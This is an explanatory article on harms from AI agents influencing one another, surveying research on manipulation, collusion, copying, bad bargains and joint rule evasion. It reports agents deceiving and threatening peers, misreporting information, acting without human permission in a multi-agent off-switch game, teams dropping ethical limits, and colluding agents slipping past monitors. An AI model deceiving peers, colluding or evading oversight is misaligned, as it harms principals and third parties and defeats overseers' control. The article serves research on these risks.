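# Harms that arise when AI agents influence, manipulate or collude with one another

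## What agents, peers and principals are, and when harm comes from their interaction

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and can act through tools, for example by sending messages, running code or buying goods. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Its peers are the other agents it encounters, whether they serve the same principal or different ones. Most current agents run on large language models (LLMs), and more and more of them share their working environments with other agents. *Worse Together* (2026), a study of teams in which every user has a separate agent, gives everyday examples. Programmers' agents share computing clusters and the queues through which new code enters a project, and several people's agents can add dishes to one group order on the delivery service DoorDash.

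A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose actions or messages affect one another. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt (2025) counts both direct messages and changes to a shared environment as interaction. An agent that books the last seat on a flight therefore affects every peer looking for one, even if they never exchange messages.

### A purchase that goes wrong without a fault

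Suppose a café owner needs an oven before she opens on the first of the month. She tells her agent to get the lowest price it can and to spend no more than €5,000. A dealer with a suitable oven tells his agent to get the highest price it can and to take no less than €4,000. Any price between the two limits suits both people. The buyer's agent opens at €3,500 and the seller's at €5,500, and each gives way in small steps because holding out serves its instructions. They settle on €4,600 after nine days. By then the café has opened without an oven and the dealer has paid for storage he did not want. Both people would have been better off agreeing to the same price on the first day, yet neither agent lied, malfunctioned or broke an instruction.

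The case is invented, but experiments have produced its main element. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) pairs LLM buyers with LLM sellers in supply-chain bargaining. When delay cost nothing, they closed a deal in more than 98% of cases and captured about 95% of the available value. When delay was costly, that share fell to about 66%. The paper compares the agents with perfectly rational bargainers, who would have kept between 93% and 100%, so the result does not show whether human negotiators would have done better. Losses can also fall on only one side. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a test of agents in consumer markets, buyers with a large budget tended to accept any price below it rather than push for a lower one.

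### One principal or several

The café owner and the dealer are separate principals with partly opposed interests. A firm that splits a job among five agents, by contrast, is their only principal. It can give all five exactly the same goal (which is rare among humans), read every log, and put one agent in charge. When agents of different principals meet in a market or on a shared platform, there may be nobody who can do all of this. *Worse Together* notes that a team lead is not always available in systems that arise on their own.

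The biggest practical difference may be how much a monitor can see. Franco and Gershenson (2026) point out in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that if a monitor could read everything every agent has seen, the group would pose the same problem as a single large agent. But agents of different parties have separate monitors, each of which sees only its own side.

Agents can cause harm even when they work as a team, and markets aren't necessarily dangerous. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) describes harm that arises when one agent delegates a task to another, even though each behaves well individually and no malicious actor is present. According to *Worse Together*, the agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 shared the goal of solving a security task. By contrast, two self-driving cars with different owners have nearly identical interests, since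 neither owner gains from a collision. The number of principals doesn't determine how far their goals diverge, so anyone assessing a group has to consider both.

### The counterfactual test

An interaction harm is a harm that would not have occurred, or would have been smaller, if the same agents had acted without affecting one another. Identifying one requires a solo baseline, which is the rate at which an agent does the harmful thing when it works alone on the same task. For example, an agent might leak customer records in 4 of 100 runs alone and in 19 of 100 runs with a peer. The interaction accounts for the extra 15 if the difference is larger than chance would produce. The other 4 are an ordinary single-agent fault.

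Without the words "or would have been smaller", the test would count only harms that are entirely absent when agents work individually, which would exclude most real cases. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) defines multi-agent risks as hazards that emerge specifically from interaction, including hazards of this kind. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, objected to the whole category, saying that multi-agent systems are more a catalyst of other risks than a risk of their own. That is probably true of many harms, and the test can still count them because a catalyst produces a difference between the two rates.

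Some bad outcomes, however large, do not count as harms from interaction. Ten agents that make the same mistake in ten separate offices cause ten single-agent harms. If the same ten agents all sell the same share in the same minute, each agent's sales lower the price the others get, and that extra loss is a harm from interaction. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) similarly distinguishes problems that arise from one agent coupled to its tools and memory from those that arise through communication, imitation, strategic influence and coordination.

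The definition is hard to apply to bargaining because an agent can't bargain alone. The assessor has to compare the outcome with something else, such as a fixed posted price or the rational benchmark in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, and the size of the harm depends on which one they choose. The test also doesn't determine who is to blame. It removes the influence between agents but leaves the agents themselves unchanged, so a harm can come from interaction and still be clearly the fault of one deceitful agent.

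### Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

Some properties hold for a group whenever they hold for each of its members. For example, if no agent in a group writes to a disk, the group doesn't either. Logicians call such a property compositional. If safety were compositional, a firm could certify its agents one at a time.

Franco and Gershenson prove that two agents can each be safe alone but dangerous together. In their example, agent α<sub>k</sub> sends the number k to its partner and stops. Agent β<sub>k</sub> runs a dangerous program if it receives k, and otherwise stops. Alone, α<sub>k</sub> never runs anything dangerous and β<sub>k</sub> never receives a number, so both are safe. Together, α<sub>i</sub> and β<sub>j</sub> are dangerous exactly when i = j.

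A second step shows that no list of approved agents can pick out exactly the safe pairs. Suppose a pair were safe exactly when both members were on the list. α<sub>1</sub> is safe with β<sub>2</sub>, and α<sub>2</sub> is safe with β<sub>1</sub>, so all four must be on it. But then α<sub>1</sub> and β<sub>1</sub> are both on the list, and together they run the dangerous program. A cautious regulator could exclude every β, but that would also forbid many harmless pairs.

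Testing an agent such as β with every possible message would still miss some dangerous pairs. Franco and Gershenson describe pairs in which neither agent requests the dangerous program under any circumstances, yet the two together carry it out. Checking the whole group avoids this problem in principle, but the number of combinations to check grows quickly. If each agent can be in N states, n agents can be in N<sup>n</sup> combinations of states, so with a thousand states each, a pair has a million combinations and a trio has a billion.

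These existence proofs use agents built for the purpose. They establish that certifying agents individually cannot rule out harm from their interaction, but they don't show how often real groups go wrong. A small experiment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough illustration with actual models. One copy of GPT-3.5 was trained on American driving rules, under which cars pull right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which cars pull left. Although each model was following a good rule, together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained copies. The models are old, the sample is small, and the experiment compared only pairs, without testing any model alone.

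The same gap exists for alignment, which means that an agent acts according to its principal's values and preferences. Hammond and colleagues argue that even capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives can end up with disastrous outcomes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisational boundaries, adds that group failures often take time to emerge and spread, so question-and-answer tests will generally miss them.

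### Three failure modes and seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues also give the most useful general taxonomy, which starts from whether people want the agents to cooperate and how closely the agents' objectives agree.

Miscoordination is the failure of agents with the same goal to act together, as with the two driving models. Conflict occurs between agents whose goals differ but partly overlap. The term is broader here than in everyday speech and covers any outcome that could be improved for one agent without making another worse off (economists say such an outcome lies off the Pareto frontier). Examples include wars, lawsuits, an overfished lake and the nine-day haggle over an oven. Collusion is cooperation between agents that people wanted to compete, and it is usually secret and harmful to somebody else.

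Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. But conflict and collusion may get worse as agents improve, because these problems come from the agents' goals, which more skilled agents are better able to achieve.

Seven risk factors can lead to these failures, largely regardless of the agents' incentives:

- Information asymmetries: one agent knows something relevant that its peer does not, which invites deception and can sink a bargain.
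- Network effects: a small change in one agent, or in who is connected to whom, can transform the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures: training and the choices of users can favour traits such as aggression or deceit, because those traits win.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another can enter feedback loops, as when two simple pricing programs on Amazon answered each other in 2011 until both were trying to sell a biology textbook for $24 million.
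- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make believable promises miss deals that would help both sides, and agents that can make them can also make believable threats.
- Emergent agency: a collection of agents can acquire goals or abilities that no member has.
- Multi-agent security: groups of agents make new kinds of attack possible and offer attackers new targets.

The factors overlap, and Hammond and colleagues do not claim the list is complete. The Cooperative AI Foundation announced the scheme in February 2025, seventeen months before the attack on Hugging Face, and wrote in *New Report* that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged.

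### Five forms of interaction harm

Agents' incentives are hard to infer from a message log. An assessor can more easily see what passed between the agents, and sorting by that gives five forms.

Manipulation is deceiving a peer or exploiting its trust to get it to do something its principal would reject. Copying is adopting a peer's error or bad conduct. A bad bargain is a deal, or a failure to reach one, that leaves one or both principals worse off than an achievable agreement would have. Collusion is cooperation between agents at the expense of a third party or their own principals. It is tacit when the agents reach it by observing and responding to one another's moves, without agreeing in words. Joint evasion of rules occurs when agents together get past a constraint that would have stopped each of them alone. A constraint is any rule or limit on an agent's conduct set by its developer,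 operator or principal.

In the table, an agent "intends" a result if its instructions or its own plan aim at it. The word implies nothing about whether the agent has an inner life.

| Form | Does any agent intend the result? | Does it take an outside attacker? | Who bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Yes, the manipulating agent | No, a peer with a rival goal is enough | Mainly the principal of the deceived agent |
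| Copying | Usually not | No, one agent's mistake can start it | The principals of the agents that copy, and anyone who relies on their work |
| Bad bargains | Usually not | No | One principal or both |
| Collusion | Sometimes; the tacit kind needs no plan | No | Customers and other third parties, or the agents' own principals |
| Joint evasion of rules | Sometimes; each agent may do only a part that looks harmless | No | Whoever set the rule, and the people it protects |

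As the attacker column shows, none of these forms requires an attacker. Outsiders can exploit all of them, though, and in a 2025 essay three researchers at SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, call it highly likely that they will try. The essay also says that agents can cause harm by accident, with no attacker involved, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise attributes such failures to the interactions themselves. Security practice mostly deals with vulnerabilities, which are fixable flaws in a particular product or component that someone can exploit. Its catalogues are poorly suited to recording harms that involve neither an attacker nor a faulty component.

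The column on intention should worry investigators more, because they may well find no guilty agent after a bad bargain or a case of copying. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) suggests, by analogy with human social learning, that agents never designed for harm may pick up bad behaviour through imitation and reinforcement. This suggestion needs experiments to support it.

The five forms only partly match the three failure modes. Collusion appears in both schemes with nearly the same meaning. Joint evasion counts as collusion when the agents work together against whoever set the rule. When each agent does its own harmless-looking part without a common aim, joint evasion falls under two of the risk factors, emergent agency and multi-agent security. Copying matches no failure mode. Hammond and colleagues place failures that stem from incompetence or weakness under the risk factors, where an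 error that spreads from agent to agent is a network effect.

Only some bad bargains count as conflict in the technical sense. The delayed oven does, because an earlier deal at the same price would have helped both sides. A buyer's agent that simply pays too much has caused no conflict in that sense, because the seller gained every euro the buyer lost and no other price would have been better for both. The buyer still has a real complaint. Manipulation raises the same difficulty whenever it only moves money from one principal to another, and Hammond and colleagues classify deception under information asymmetries.

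The table has no separate row for miscoordination. The two driving models had incompatible habits, but neither deceived the other, copied it or made a deal with it. The closest row is copying, because agents that all make the same choice can also get in one another's way, as when ten delivery agents send their vans down the same street.

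## How to show that a harm came from the interaction

A message log rarely shows whether agents influenced one another. An agent that takes a shortcut after reading about it in a peer's message might have taken it anyway. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes this difficulty in the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were taking part. But an agent was unlikely to find the group's message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents that read the board may have been the ones most inclined to misbehave.

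Separating influence from inclination takes an experiment with five steps:

1. Measure the solo baseline. Run one agent on the task many times, with the model, instructions and tools it will have in the group, and count how often it does the harmful thing.
2. Run the group on the same task and count again.
3. Cut or alter one channel between the agents, such as direct messages or a shared folder, and leave everything else as it was.
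4. Repeat the group runs, with the channel open and with it cut, until chance becomes an unlikely explanation for the difference.
5. Compare the rates for agents alone, agents together with the channel cut, and agents together with the channel open.

### Fifty agents and one rule

Suppose a firm forbids its agents to open customer files without permission, and an agent working alone breaks the rule in 2% of runs. Fifty such agents working independently will produce one violator on average (50 × 0.02). The chance that none of them breaks the rule is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one violator is about 64%. A single violator among fifty agents is therefore not evidence that the agents influenced one another. Three or more violators would turn up by chance in about 8% of such groups, and four or more in just under 2%.

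Even four violators are weak evidence that the interaction caused the harm if the baseline rate is uncertain. Two violations in 100 solo runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 7%, and at that rate fifty independent agents would produce three or four violators on average.

Fourteen violators, however, would be very unlikely by chance. If the solo rate is 2%, the probability that fifty independent agents would produce fourteen or more violators is less than one in a trillion. If the solo rate is 7%, the probability is still only about six in a million.

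That rules out independence, but agents can fail together without influencing one another. Perhaps the system that grants permissions broke down that morning, and opening the files without permission was the only quick way to finish. Each agent might then break the rule 28% of the time without any contact with the others, and fifty agents would again produce fourteen violators. To tell the two explanations apart, the firm has to recreate the breakdown and run all fifty agents with their messages blocked. The table gives the average number of violators per fifty agents that each explanation predicts. The last column shows one example of a mixed cause.

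| Condition | Messages spread the violation | The breakdown caused it | Both contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alone on a normal day | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fifty agents during the breakdown, messages blocked | 1 | 14 | 6 |
| Fifty agents during the breakdown, messages open | 14 | 14 | 14 |

In the mixed case, the breakdown accounts for five extra violators and the messages account for eight. Steps 1 and 2 are not enough because only the middle row differs between the columns.

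Agents can also influence one another through a shared environment, as when one agent leaves a note in a common folder and others act on it. The firm can test for this by giving each agent its own copy of the folder as it stood at the start.

### Repeating the runs and keeping them comparable

When agents can influence one another, fourteen violators in one group are not fourteen separate pieces of evidence, because one early violation may have set off the other thirteen. The firm therefore needs to repeat the whole group run. If the effect is large, this needn't take hundreds of runs. Suppose the firm runs four groups with messages open and four with messages blocked, and every open group has more violators than every blocked one. Chance alone would produce that ordering only once in 70 times. A smaller or less consistent effect would take many more runs to detect.

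The solo agent also needs an amount of computing comparable to the group's. A group of fifty usually reads and writes far more text than one agent, and the extra computing can change the result by itself. Anthropic, for instance, compared how many software vulnerabilities swarms of agents and individual agents found. According to Anderson, the numbers were similar once Anthropic adjusted for the amount of text they processed. Without that adjustment, an assessor might have attributed the effect of the extra computing to the interaction.

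Blocking messages removes the useful ones along with the harmful ones, and agents that can't share information may do less of everything, including harm. It is often better to alter the messages, either by removing only the passages about the forbidden shortcut or by replacing a peer's messages with those from a run in which no agent broke the rule.

### Fifteen risks in simulated workflows

*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest set of experiments so far, covering fifteen risks in four groups. In the simulations, LLM agents compete for resources, pass work from one to the next or reach a joint decision. Each simulation has a fixed definition of failure. The stated plan was to hold the agents' roles and goals constant and change only features of the interaction, such as incentives, who can talk to whom,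 or which agent counts as an authority.

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Exploiting incentives | Tacit collusion; capturing a scarce resource; avoiding unattractive tasks; withholding or misreporting information; exploiting private knowledge in a negotiation |
| Poor collective judgement | Following a mistaken majority; deferring to a mistaken authority |
| Failure to adapt | Deadlock without an arbitrator; sticking to outdated instructions; failing to ask for clarification; duplicating work; abandoning assigned roles for reward |
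| Other | Overusing a shared resource; hiding messages inside ordinary text; losing meaning as information passes from agent to agent |

How often a failure recurred varied widely, and so did the quality of the comparison.

| Experiment | What changed between conditions | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a medical treatment | A note to later agents that a mistaken senior clinician is highly experienced | 10 of 10 runs with the note, 0 of 10 without |
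| Choosing a remedy for a faulty phone | Whether mistaken analysts or well-informed engineers form the majority | 6 of 8 runs with an analyst majority, 1 of 8 with an engineer majority |
| Dividing up three tasks | Whether one or two of the tasks pay badly | 5 of 6 runs with badly paid tasks, 1 of 6 without |
| Relaying a map between drones | Nothing | 8 of 8 runs contained false reports |
| Judging a false news story | Nothing | 6 of 10 final verdicts were wrong |

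The treatment experiment comes closest to the procedure above. Five agents handled each case in sequence. In all twenty runs, one agent recommended the plan that clinical guidelines support, and then an agent playing a senior clinician recommended a worse one. Two later agents, an auditor and a summariser, followed the bad advice in all ten runs where their instructions stressed the clinician's experience, even though those instructions also warned that authorities can be wrong. They followed it in none of the other ten. A split this clean would occur by chance less than once in 90,000 tries. The pipeline may still be unsafe without that emphasis, because zero failures in ten runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 30%.

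In the drone experiment, one drone had the full map and told another what each location was worth. Its instructions were to maximise the team's score first and its own score second. It misreported about 56% of the values on average, typically by swapping a location worth 2 with one worth 1, which would lead its partner to choose the poorer one. But the experiment has no version in which the drone had no score of its own to maximise, so it can't show whether the drone was deceiving its partner for gain or just making errors.

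The news experiment is harder to interpret. Seven agents gathered popular coverage, three checked specialist sources, and a summary agent gave the verdict. Huang and colleagues suggest that the summary agent conformed to a false majority, but in four of the six runs with a wrong verdict, more agents had labelled the story fake than true. In those four runs the summary agent did not follow a majority, though the popularity of the sources may have misled it. A useful control would give the same articles to one agent working alone.

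Some experiments included a control and still gave mixed results. In a price negotiation, a supplier that knew the buyer's maximum price captured up to 68% of the available gain. A vague hint that the buyer was in a hurry slightly lowered the supplier's share with one set of prices and raised it with another. When the supplier had firm information about the buyer's urgency and lack of alternatives, but didn't know the maximum price, almost no negotiations ended in agreement with one of the two sets.

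Whether there was a harm at all can depend on the choice of baseline. In another simulation, three agents, A, B and C, each had a job with a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage, and they shared one processor with 20 cheap hours. After finishing a stage, an agent could move one other agent to the front of the queue. A did this in four of six trials and never chose B. When the favour was free, A and C tended to take turns, which used all 20 cheap hours (6 + 6 + 4 + 4) and left none for B. When each favour carried an $80 fee, the alliance between A and C broke up early.

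B clearly lost, since it would have finished easily if it had run alone. But under ordinary queueing, all three agents would have completed their first stage. With two cheap hours left, none could then have afforded to finish. The alliance therefore harmed B while also raising the number of finished jobs from zero to two. Huang and colleagues count this pattern as a failure, but a principal who owned all three agents might disagree.

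These simulations show that ordinary models can produce such failures without being told to. They can't show how common the failures are in deployed systems, because most conditions ran only three to ten times and the scenarios made failure more likely. The prompts supplied much of the motive by making some agents reward-seeking and the clinician biased, and each scenario included a clear opportunity for the failure under study.

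### Organisations that behave worse than a single agent

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares one agent with a group built from the same model. Most of the lead researchers work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models that the study focuses on. The paper defines an organisation as a set of agents that have different roles, communicate and pursue a common goal.

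In each of the twelve tasks, business success conflicts with good conduct. Ten require a consultant's proposal and are based on conduct that US regulators formally alleged to be unlawful, such as discriminatory lending by a bank seeking higher profits. The other two require software. One program recommends news articles from a collection in which false stories attract more views, and the other determines which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis when treatment costs eight times as much as discharge.

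Two adjustments made the comparison fair to the solo agent. When writing proposals, it received the list of roles and an instruction to simulate the organisation's discussion first. When writing software, it could make more attempts because it had to do all the work itself. An LLM grader scored each proposal from 1 to 7 against Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of how its models should behave.

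With Claude Opus 4.1, organisations did better than solo agents on business goals but scored 2.92 points lower on conduct. Part of the gap arose because solo agents refused more often, and a refusal earns a perfect conduct score. With all refusals excluded, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters also judged 74 of the proposals independently of the grader. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the organisations an average of 0.38 and the solo agents 0.72, a somewhat smaller gap than the grader's 0.42 against 0.85.

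The transcripts suggest two causes. When a manager agent divided a job into pieces, ethical limits tended to get lost unless it wrote them into each piece. Agents with a narrow assignment, such as financial projections, did not raise ethical concerns. Agents with a wider view raised them by email, but their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to them. In the software teams, reviewers were little help. In one run, an agent approved a plan to maximise misinformation, although its own part of the program was more balanced.

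This account is plausible, but it rests on reading transcripts. Replacing one agent with an organisation changes several things at once, including the roles, the division of work and the messages. Shen and colleagues varied the structure, size and connections of 90 organisations and found that the gap depended little on these features. A test of the email explanation would have to go further, for example by forcing every agent to answer a colleague's ethical objection before continuing.

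The effect also depends heavily on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap on the proposals shrank from 2.9 points to about 0.3, and on the sepsis task it almost disappeared. On the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved better both alone and in a team, but the gap stayed as large as before. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a large gap, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent one (GPT-4.1 scored low on conduct both alone and in a team). The paper's title now has "can be" where an earlier version had "are", which fits these results. A buyer can't assume that a team will behave worse than its members, or that a better-behaved model will close the gap. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, attribute another kind of group misalignment to conformity.

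### Two agents that would each accept an off switch

An agent is corrigible if it lets people oversee it, correct it and shut it down. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that two agents can each be corrigible alone but stop being corrigible when they are together.

Their starting point is an older model with one agent and one human overseer. The agent can act at once, wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off. It doesn't know how much the action is worth to the human, so it works with an average estimate μ and a variance σ² that measures its uncertainty. Switching off is worth 0. The human knows the true value but sometimes chooses badly, and a number β measures how erratic those choices are. With normally distributed beliefs, the agent prefers to wait exactly when

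|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β.

The human's judgement is more valuable to the agent when the agent is uncertain, and less valuable when the human is erratic. With σ² = 1 and β = 1, the agent waits if its estimate is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose a firm has two advertising campaigns, each controlled by a different agent. Both agents want what is best for the firm, but each is optimistic about its own campaign (0.48) and pessimistic about the other (−0.48). If both campaigns run, campaign 1 gets 40% of the budget and campaign 2 gets 60%, so their joint value is 0.4 times the value of campaign 1 plus 0.6 times the value of campaign 2. Each cell below gives the result agent 1 expects, then the result agent 2 expects.

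| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

When agent 2 is off, agent 1 prefers waiting (0.49) to acting (0.48), so it passes a solo test, as does agent 2. But if both agents are on and waiting, agent 1 can do slightly better by acting (0.41 against 0.39). Agent 2 then does better by acting as well (0.10 against 0.03). Once both act, neither gains by switching. This is the only stable outcome in which each agent makes a definite choice, and both expect less from it than from waiting together.

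If agent 1 waits while agent 2 acts, the human may decide to run campaign 2 alone, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Agent 1 can prevent that by launching its own campaign without permission, even though neither agent wants to escape oversight for its own sake.

Corrigibility carries over to the group when the joint value is the sum of the separate values. The other agents' actions then add the same amount to each of an agent's options, so an agent that prefers to wait still does, however many agents there are. A small departure from the sum can change this. An agent with an estimate of 0.4 is below the threshold of 0.5 for acting, so it waits when alone. If running both actions brings a fixed bonus of 0.15, then once a peer has acted, the agent's estimate of what its own action would add rises to 0.55, and it acts.

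In the advertising example, each agent prefers waiting alone by only about 0.01. Agrawal and colleagues report similar breakdowns under many other ways of combining values, so the example isn't an isolated case. Their model is still very different from a working system. Its two agents choose at the same time and cannot talk to each other, and the paper includes no experiments with AI models.

Communication might help in some cases. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries whose AI systems face a shared cyber threat. If both systems wait for human approval, each country gets a payoff of 6. If both act without waiting, each gets 3. Both outcomes are stable because each agent does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so credible assurances could lead them to the better outcome. In the advertising case, assurances alone would fail because agent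 1 gains by acting even when it is certain agent 2 will wait.

### What current test suites and system cards measure

Some newer test suites put agents in groups, but mostly to study attacks. *WeClawArena* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives agents with different owners separate files, tools and permissions, then sets them joint tasks such as agreeing a sale or booking a trip. Each of its 124 basic tasks has one version without an attacker and four with hostile material aimed at collaboration, security, privacy or the rules on who may approve what, making 620 versions in total.

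Wang and colleagues score harm separately from success at the task, because a team can close a sale and still leak the buyer's secret budget. The separation also matters for weak teams, which may look safe only because they fail at everything. Across all versions, the best model's success rate ranged from 34% on software engineering tasks to 83% on travel. The agents still interact in the version without an attacker, so the comparison measures the effect of the attack, not the effect of having peers.

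*ORBIT* (2026), by Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, is closer to what the five-step procedure needs.

 

The suite lets a researcher change the attack, the defence, the task or the links between agents while holding the rest of the experiment fixed. Separate switches control whether an agent sees its peers' actions and whether it sees their reasoning, so a researcher can cut one channel at a time. It covers misuse, hostile instructions hidden in data, compromised agents and collusion, as well as misbehaviour and poor coordination without any attacker.

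Hagag and colleagues give each agent a score of 0 if it refuses to take part in an attack, 0.5 if it plans a harmful step and 1 if it carries one out. They average these scores to measure how far the attack spread, and count the attack as successful if any agent scores 1. For example, if five agents score 1, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, the attack succeeded and its spread was 0.3.

The success measure can rise with group size even when agents don't influence one another. If each agent independently carries out a harmful step 2% of the time, the attack succeeds against about 10% of groups of five and 64% of groups of fifty. The average score doesn't have this problem, and neither does comparing defences within the same group, which is how Hagag and colleagues mainly use the suite. They found that monitors checking one action at a time cut a compromised agent's success rate by 60 percentage points on a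 set of coding tasks, but gave no measurable protection against colluding agents.

Other safety tests are a poor substitute for testing agents in groups. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* catalogues 40 such tests and compares how twelve models rank on four of them. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), which is no better than chance. The four tests cover misuse, hostile instructions in data and misaligned goals, but not multi-agent risk. If the rankings from single-agent tests don't match even one another, there is little reason to expect those tests to predict what a group will do.

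Developers publish few multi-agent tests of their own. In late August 2026, Anderson found only two examples in system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's capabilities and safety tests. One was a set of basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5, and the other was Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. Anderson works on multi-agent safety and helped create ORBIT, so he has an interest in more testing of this kind. A single new card could also make his count outdated.

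## One agent manipulating another

An LLM agent works out each step from its context, which is everything it has read and written during a job. This includes the principal's instructions, web pages, tool output and messages from peers. Developers label these sources and train models to give the principal's words more weight, but the software does not enforce this ranking. A message from a peer can therefore steer an agent much as an instruction does.

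Training also makes agents easier to manipulate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) notes that most applications test models in settings where their only job is to do what the user asks, so the models meet few senders who want to exploit them. Unlike someone who has bought a few used cars and learned to discount the seller's claims, an agent often starts a job with no memory of dealing with anyone dishonest.

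*Under the Influence* (2026) found that even models that reason extremely well in a range of environments follow malicious advice in those same environments. The paper proposes keeping the advice out of the agent's own reasoning by using separate queries. One query identifies the action the adviser recommends, another estimates how good its result would be, and a third picks an action independently.

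### False reports, borrowed authority, tone and rank

Suppose a dealer's agent tells a café owner's agent that another buyer has offered €4,900 for an oven, when no such buyer exists. The café owner's agent has no way to check the claim.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such lies work between equals. Two agents had to agree on a meeting time for their users, and one had instructions to use a particular method to get its preferred slot.

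| Instruction to the first agent | Got its preferred slot | No meeting agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate fairly | 2.7% | Not compared here |
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Threaten | 53.5% | 44.7% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |

Persuasion and threats often backfired because the target offered a compromise and the manipulating agent held out for more. The threatening agents also had fewer turns to reach a deal, so their figure of 44.7% may be too high. When the target was a reviewer rather than an equal, deception again had a larger effect than persuasion or threats.

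An agent borrows authority when it claims to speak for somebody the target obeys. The dealer's agent might write that the café owner has already approved a higher price. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) tested four kinds of pressure on old models, such as Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Claims of executive permission did the most damage, cutting agents' compliance with rules by nearly 49% on average. In *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), by Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, simulated customers pressed newer support agents to change accounts without verification. Five of the seven models never did so. Ministral 3B, a small model, gave in mainly when the customer claimed authority. A system message told these agents whether the customer had passed verification, an advantage the café's agent lacks.

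It's also unclear how much the claimed rank matters. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents went along with a stated norm 80% to 88% of the time, whether a few people had mentioned it casually or top management had ordered it.

Tone can make a claim more persuasive without adding evidence. The dealer's agent might say it is certain that prices will rise tomorrow, or plead that its owner faces ruin. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, gave a deciding agent the opinions of five peers, some of them secretly instructed to argue for a wrong answer. Longer arguments for the wrong answer misled the agent more. Ko and colleagues single out appeals to credibility and logic as persuasive, but not appeals to emotion. However, *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential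 Decision Making?* (2026) found that an emotional context can alter agents' decisions even when nobody is attacking them.

A peer agent's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In one test from *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents debating hard arithmetic problems reported an average confidence of 98.1 out of 100 but were correct 14.4% of the time.

Pressure from a superior agent is harder to resist because most of a superior's orders are legitimate. If the café belonged to a chain, a planning agent might tell the buying agent to pay €4,900 without giving a reason. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, found that agents that plan and delegate were the most effective manipulators, ahead of specialists such as a weather agent. They hypothesize that this is because a team expects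 a planner to hand out tasks, whereas a dangerous request from a weather agent looks odd.

Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, tested whether rank influences agents when no deception is involved. An agent playing an auditor estimated a figure in a company's accounts, then received a message saying that someone considered the estimate too high or too low, with no reason given. An objection from the partner in charge of the audit significantly shifted the average estimate in nine of the twelve model settings tested, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. An objection from a colleague of equal rank did so in seven, or in three after a correction for the number of tests. The GPT-6 models and Opus 5.5 moved almost only towards the more cautious figure.

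The client's finance chief had much less success. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and all the GPT-6 settings never moved an estimate towards the client's figure at his request. When a challenger hinted at a promotion or a job, the agents gave way less and called the hint a threat to their independence. The challengers were only roles described in text. Still, these agents discount a source with an obvious interest in the answer, so a manipulator has good reason to hide its interest.

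### Four scouts, one of them lying

Anthropic's article, published in August 2026, reports two experiments on trust between agents. In the first, an agent called the listener makes ten to fifteen decisions about a world it can't see, such as which route to take. It receives reports from four scripted scouts, which cover overlapping parts of the world. One scout lies at a fixed rate about things that matter to the decision, and the listener gets no warning that a scout may be unreliable.

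When several scouts report on the same road, a listener can find the one that is lying. Suppose traffic moves at 60 km/h on the north road and 50 km/h on the south road. Scouts A and B report 60 for the north road, but scout D reports 20. If the listener averages the three reports, it gets about 47 and takes the slower south road. If it notices that D contradicts the other two, it can drop D's report and take the north road. It also has to remember D's false report, because D may be the only scout watching the next road.

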